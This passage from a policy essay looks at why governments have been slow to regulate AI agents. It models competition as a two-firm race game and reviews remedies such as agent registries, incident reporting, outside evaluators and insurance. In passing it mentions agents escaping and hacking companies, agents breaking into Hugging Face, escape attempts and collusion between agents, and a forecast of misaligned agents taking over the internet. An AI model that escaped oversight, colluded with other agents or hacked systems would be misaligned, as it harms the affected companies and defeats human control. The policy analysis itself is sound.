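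UK financial regulation governs conduct instead of products, but Reed and colleagues find that it is also under strain, because it relies on people who can foresee and control risks. They cite a review for the Financial Conduct Authority that warns that regulators may be unable to identify who is responsible for a decision an AI system made. If agents are as hard to regulate under conduct rules as under product rules, a better definition of the product will do little to solve the problem.

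### General law and familiar tools

Some governments may think they already have enough law. India's guidelines take this position, and Mohanty, their lead writer, expects existing regulations to deal with many of the risks from agents. An article on Just Security similarly argues that governance of agents should build on international law that isn't specific to AI. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, agrees that this law matters but lists weak enforcement and unclear liability among the remaining gaps.

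The EU is a counterexample, because it wrote the AI Act despite already having strong data protection and product liability laws. India prefers to rely on existing law but has made an exception with its binding rules on AI-generated media.

One explanation for sparse regulation is that officials think existing law is sufficient. Court cases would help to test this. If people harmed by agents usually recover their losses, officials were right to wait. If claims fail because nobody can show who was at fault, and officials still say existing law is sufficient, they probably have another reason for not acting.

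A fourth explanation is that institutions regulate the risks their existing tools can address. The analyst who scored 21 governance instruments concluded that coverage follows institutional capability rather than the size of the risk. AI companies already test their models, so their safety frameworks cover testing at length. Large-scale job losses would need coordinated action by labour ministries, schools and welfare systems, and the instruments contain little about them. The UK's data regulator also fits the pattern, since its powers cover only personal data.

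A lack of suitable tools is a poor explanation for the sparse regulation of agents in US banking. Regulators had a suitable tool in their guidance on model risk, but they excluded agents from the 2026 version.

Regulators that lack legal tools are hard to tell apart from regulators that are satisfied with existing law, because both apply old rules to AI agents. If a lack of tools is the reason, an agency should act soon after it gains a new power. The EU's AI Office sent its first information requests within a month of gaining enforcement powers. This suggests that a lack of powers had been holding it back, although the summer's incidents would have given any regulator a reason to act quickly.

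### Competition as a two-firm game

Competition could discourage binding limits even if everyone involved preferred safer systems. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, before today's agents existed. A company that spends less on safety can develop faster, which gives its rivals a reason to cut their own spending. They may all end up with riskier systems and roughly the same competitive positions as before.

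*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) use the same payoffs for a race between two firms, each of which develops either safely or unsafely in each round. Two safe firms earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe firms earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its rival earns 0.6. The dilemma arises because an unsafe firm builds up a risk of an accident that would wipe out everything it has earned. Without that risk, the firms would do better if both were unsafe.

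Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and ends with a prize of 100, which the firms split if they tie. Two safe firms finish with 59 each (50 + 9), while two unsafe firms finish with 68 each (50 + 18) if neither has an accident. With payoffs in this proportion, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* calculates that both firms do better by being safe once the chance of an accident exceeds about 13%.

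Now let the chance be 20%, and let a firm that is unsafe alone take the whole prize unless it has an accident. The expected payoffs, rounded, are:

| | Firm B is safe | Firm B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is safe** | A 59, B 59 | A 5, B 97 |
| **Firm A is unsafe** | A 97, B 5 | A 54, B 54 |

Firm A earns more by being unsafe whatever B does. If B is safe, A earns 97 instead of 59, and if B is unsafe, A earns 54 instead of 5. B faces the same choice, so both choose to be unsafe and earn 54 each, although they would have earned 59 each if both had been safe.

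An expected fine of 50 for unsafe development would lead A to choose safety whatever its rival did. Against a safe rival, A would get 47 from unsafe development and 59 from safe development. Against an unsafe rival, it would get 4 from unsafe development and 5 from safe development. If the regulator caught only half the violations, the fine would have to be 100 to have the same effect. If only A's country imposed the fine, A would choose safety and get 5 while B took the prize. Companies and governments that refuse to act alone have this outcome in mind.

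The table counts only the firms' own losses. It leaves out losses to others, such as a company that an escaped agent hacks. The public could therefore need a limit even where the two firms see no dilemma.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July for an international framework to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone. US companies and policymakers also fear losing the lead to China. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government opposed state AI rules over concerns about overregulation, while international summits turned from safety towards investment and adoption.

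Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is harder to explain, since no law required it and no rival had agreed to wait. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how firms that care only about profit can still hold back in this way. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

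In this model, when firms hold back, the leader eventually pauses while the follower races to catch up. Anthropic's delay looks a little like that, since *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the company as currently winning the race. But a six-week delay may have been only a small sacrifice. If a rival released a stronger model and Anthropic still waited, that would be better evidence against the competition explanation.

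The model also shows why a risk that most people would consider intolerable could be too small to restrain the firms. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced, and safety research moves at half their top speed. When the firms' capabilities start level with safety research, they gain from holding back together only if the annual risk of disaster from racing exceeds about 10% (half of 20%). The Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities over five years is equivalent to a little under 5% a year. Many of the catastrophes on the panel's scale, such as a $100 billion loss to society, would not end either firm's profits.

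Competition is a weaker explanation for the lack of rules on everyday agents. A spending cap or an activity log costs a developer little and may attract customers. China has also imposed binding rules on humanlike chatbots, even though it is competing hard in AI. If governments don't require even cheap safeguards such as caps and logs, competition is probably not the main reason.

Competition doesn't always defeat safety rules. Askell and colleagues note that drug companies also gain by being early to market, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of failures. Their argument about AI also assumes that being first brings an advantage. If later companies can copy the leader cheaply, companies have less reason to race.

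### Definitions, tests and trust in experts

A legislator may accept that agents are dangerous and still not know what to require. Brookings' research programme *Agentic AI Evaluation* starts from the point that effective governance depends on measurement. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues, 2026) finds that many existing tests are ill-suited to systems that act over time and pursue open-ended goals. A tester can mark a chatbot's answer right or wrong, but an agent that takes two hundred steps may reach the right result and still delete something important on the way.

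Definitions cause similar trouble. Mohanty chose not to define agents because fixed definitions become obsolete as the technology changes. *Mind The Gap* (2026) blames the way legal institutions use technical knowledge, not a lack of will. Competent lawyers wrote the existing frameworks without enough help from engineers, so the rules focus on a system's apparent "reasoning" and miss the design decisions that create much of the risk, such as which tools and data an agent can use.

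Lawmakers may also doubt the experts. According to Bullock, US officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months until Anthropic announced Mythos. A demonstration of hacking ability seems to have persuaded them.

Uncertainty doesn't always stop legislators. The EU and California both wrote binding duties that depend on how much computation went into training a model, although this is a crude measure of danger. If measurement is the obstacle, we would expect the first rules where tests are good, even if experts are more worried about something else. The June executive order is some evidence for this, since it set up government testing for cyber capabilities, which researchers can measure fairly well. But Mythos had just alarmed officials about hacking, so they might have started there anyway.

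### From a severe rating to a new rule

Even if legislators fully trusted the experts, a severe rating would not by itself justify a new rule. Legislators would also need reason to think that some measure reduces the risk, that companies will not adopt it unless a new law requires it, and that its benefits exceed its costs. The Delphi study deals mainly with the size of the risk.

Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard that advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact, then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. This is a sensible way to decide what to look at first, but it is less useful for choosing rules because the largest risk may also be the hardest to reduce. If two disasters would do the same damage, cutting the chance of one from 2% to 1% prevents ten times as much expected harm as cutting the chance of the other from 20% to 19.9%.

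The value of a rule also depends heavily on whether the estimates are right. The panel thought pragmatic mitigations would lower the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 9.5 percentage points over five years. If the catastrophe caused a loss of $100 billion, the smallest that counts as one on the panel's scale, that reduction would be worth $9.5 billion. If the experts overstated the effect tenfold, it would be worth $950 million. If a law also achieved only a tenth of that smaller reduction, it would be worth $95 million. A law that covers a handful of frontier developers might well cost less than that, but a full compliance assessment for every travel assistant would probably cost more. The figures would be far higher for a catastrophe that killed a million people.

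Rules can have harmful side effects too. Askell and colleagues warn that badly designed regulation can discourage innovation and even increase risk, and that AI companies can move to other countries fairly easily. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that supplies an AI model and several firms that build on it. Requirements on the firms have mixed effects when competition is severe. A moderate minimum on the provider's safety investment always helps, as long as the firms still invest something themselves. But the firms invest less in safety as the provider invests more, so a strict rule for OpenAI could lead some businesses that build on its models to check their own agents less carefully.

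Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. Karpf accepts that commercial pressure makes AI riskier, but he does not want the industry to regulate itself, or Anthropic's chief executive to have so much influence over how fast AI develops. Both concerns are stronger reasons to be careful about who writes the rules than to have no rules.

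Legislating too early also risks writing the wrong idea into law. Requiring human approval of every tool call might have looked prudent when agents took five steps, but today it would cause the alert fatigue that worries IMDA.

One argument against waiting to regulate is that some harm cannot be undone. Askell and colleagues say that responsible development generally requires a very low risk of irreversible catastrophe, which fits what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle". Waiting is useful when lawmakers can learn from mistakes and correct them. A refund can make up for a bad flight booking, but lawsuits and lost customers come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Bad laws can also be hard to undo, though the EU amended the AI Act within two years of its entry into force. The precautionary argument is strong for the worst outcomes but does little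 to justify new rules for small errors, such as an agent ordering too much flour.

Another reply is that governments have to start before the evidence is complete because lawmaking takes so long. In June Amodei described a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" and worried that early measures were at least a year behind the technology. The EU's duties for recruitment agents will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet. If he is right, even a law passed in January would come too late if it took effect 18 months later.

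His forecast is uncertain, and his company has a commercial interest in the rules. But the general point about delay doesn't depend on either. It is a reason to start with measures that produce information and are easy to amend, and to leave detailed definitions until later.

### Remedies and the causes they address

If the law concentrates on products while the risk depends on how people use an agent, authorities need a way to trace agents in use. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design that came out of a workshop in August. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which links it to a responsible person or company and issues an identifier. A shop or bank sees only the identifier, but when the stakes are higher it can ask the registry for more information, such as what the agent has authority to do. If the agent causes harm, legal process can reveal who is responsible for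 it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed agent identifiers, along with certificates that an issuer could revoke.

Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start registration without new legislation. The main weakness is that people who want to avoid responsibility will not register. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have had no reason to show identification either. An identifier is more useful where somebody can refuse service without one, for example when an agent opens a bank account or rents AI chips. Registries would also hold sensitive data, and they would need a way to handle agents that split into copies or merge.

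Incident reporting would help address doubts about expert estimates by replacing some judgements with counts. *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a Cooperative AI Foundation memo from a workshop held with the Brookings Institution, calls for ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures. Hadfield and colleagues also want developers to publish "deployment cards", perhaps quarterly, including figures on escape attempts and collusion between agents.

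A company can report only what it detects, so a developer that caught 90 of 100 escape attempts would look nine times worse than one that caught 10. The EU's reporting duty is also limited, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, because it applies only when a company can establish a causal link between the AI system and the incident. That is difficult if a model, an outside tool and a customer's settings all contributed. A duty to report near misses would need a looser test.

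Required evaluations make most sense if competition is the problem, because a firm that holds back needs to know that its rival is doing the same. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, since a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before anyone responds. In a September essay, Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to each frontier company, similar to the access of supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In November he included these evaluators in an outline for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of development. He acknowledges that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support.

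The Institute for Security and Technology warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that a rule requiring tests before release will be only as strong as the capacity of the US government's testing centre. It adds that, with roughly five frontier companies, government-run tests could be faster and more independent than tests run by a new industry of private assessors.

General law mostly compensates people after they are harmed, which helps little if an agent does something irreversible. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* describes proposals for human approval of certain actions, automatic monitoring and a way to shut agents down. Hadfield and colleagues consider limiting the kinds of payment an agent can make and freezing the accounts of rogue agents. But strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse and oversight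 is weak. Somebody also has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous. Gardhouse and colleagues raise the same problem with emergency stops, which work only if designers can anticipate what should trigger them.

Another weakness of general law is that the responsible company may be unable to pay. Compulsory or widely used insurance would address this. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists insurance, along with liability and procurement standards, as a way to encourage careful behaviour. Insurance would suit the bakery whose agent deletes a supplier's records, but it is much less suitable for catastrophes. Askell and colleagues point out that those losses could be too large for any company or insurer to cover.

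More technical staff would help regulators that lack suitable tools or cannot judge a developer's tests. The experts who led drafting of the EU's code of practice proposed 100 staff for the unit that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and 200 for the AI Act as a whole, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Recruitment is the main difficulty. The research organisation METR offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles, far more than the EU's AI Office pays its senior technical staff. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that the Act does not make clear how the office should obtain the computing power to test advanced models. If competition keeps governments from setting limits, a larger staff will not help much, because the regulator will have no limits to enforce.
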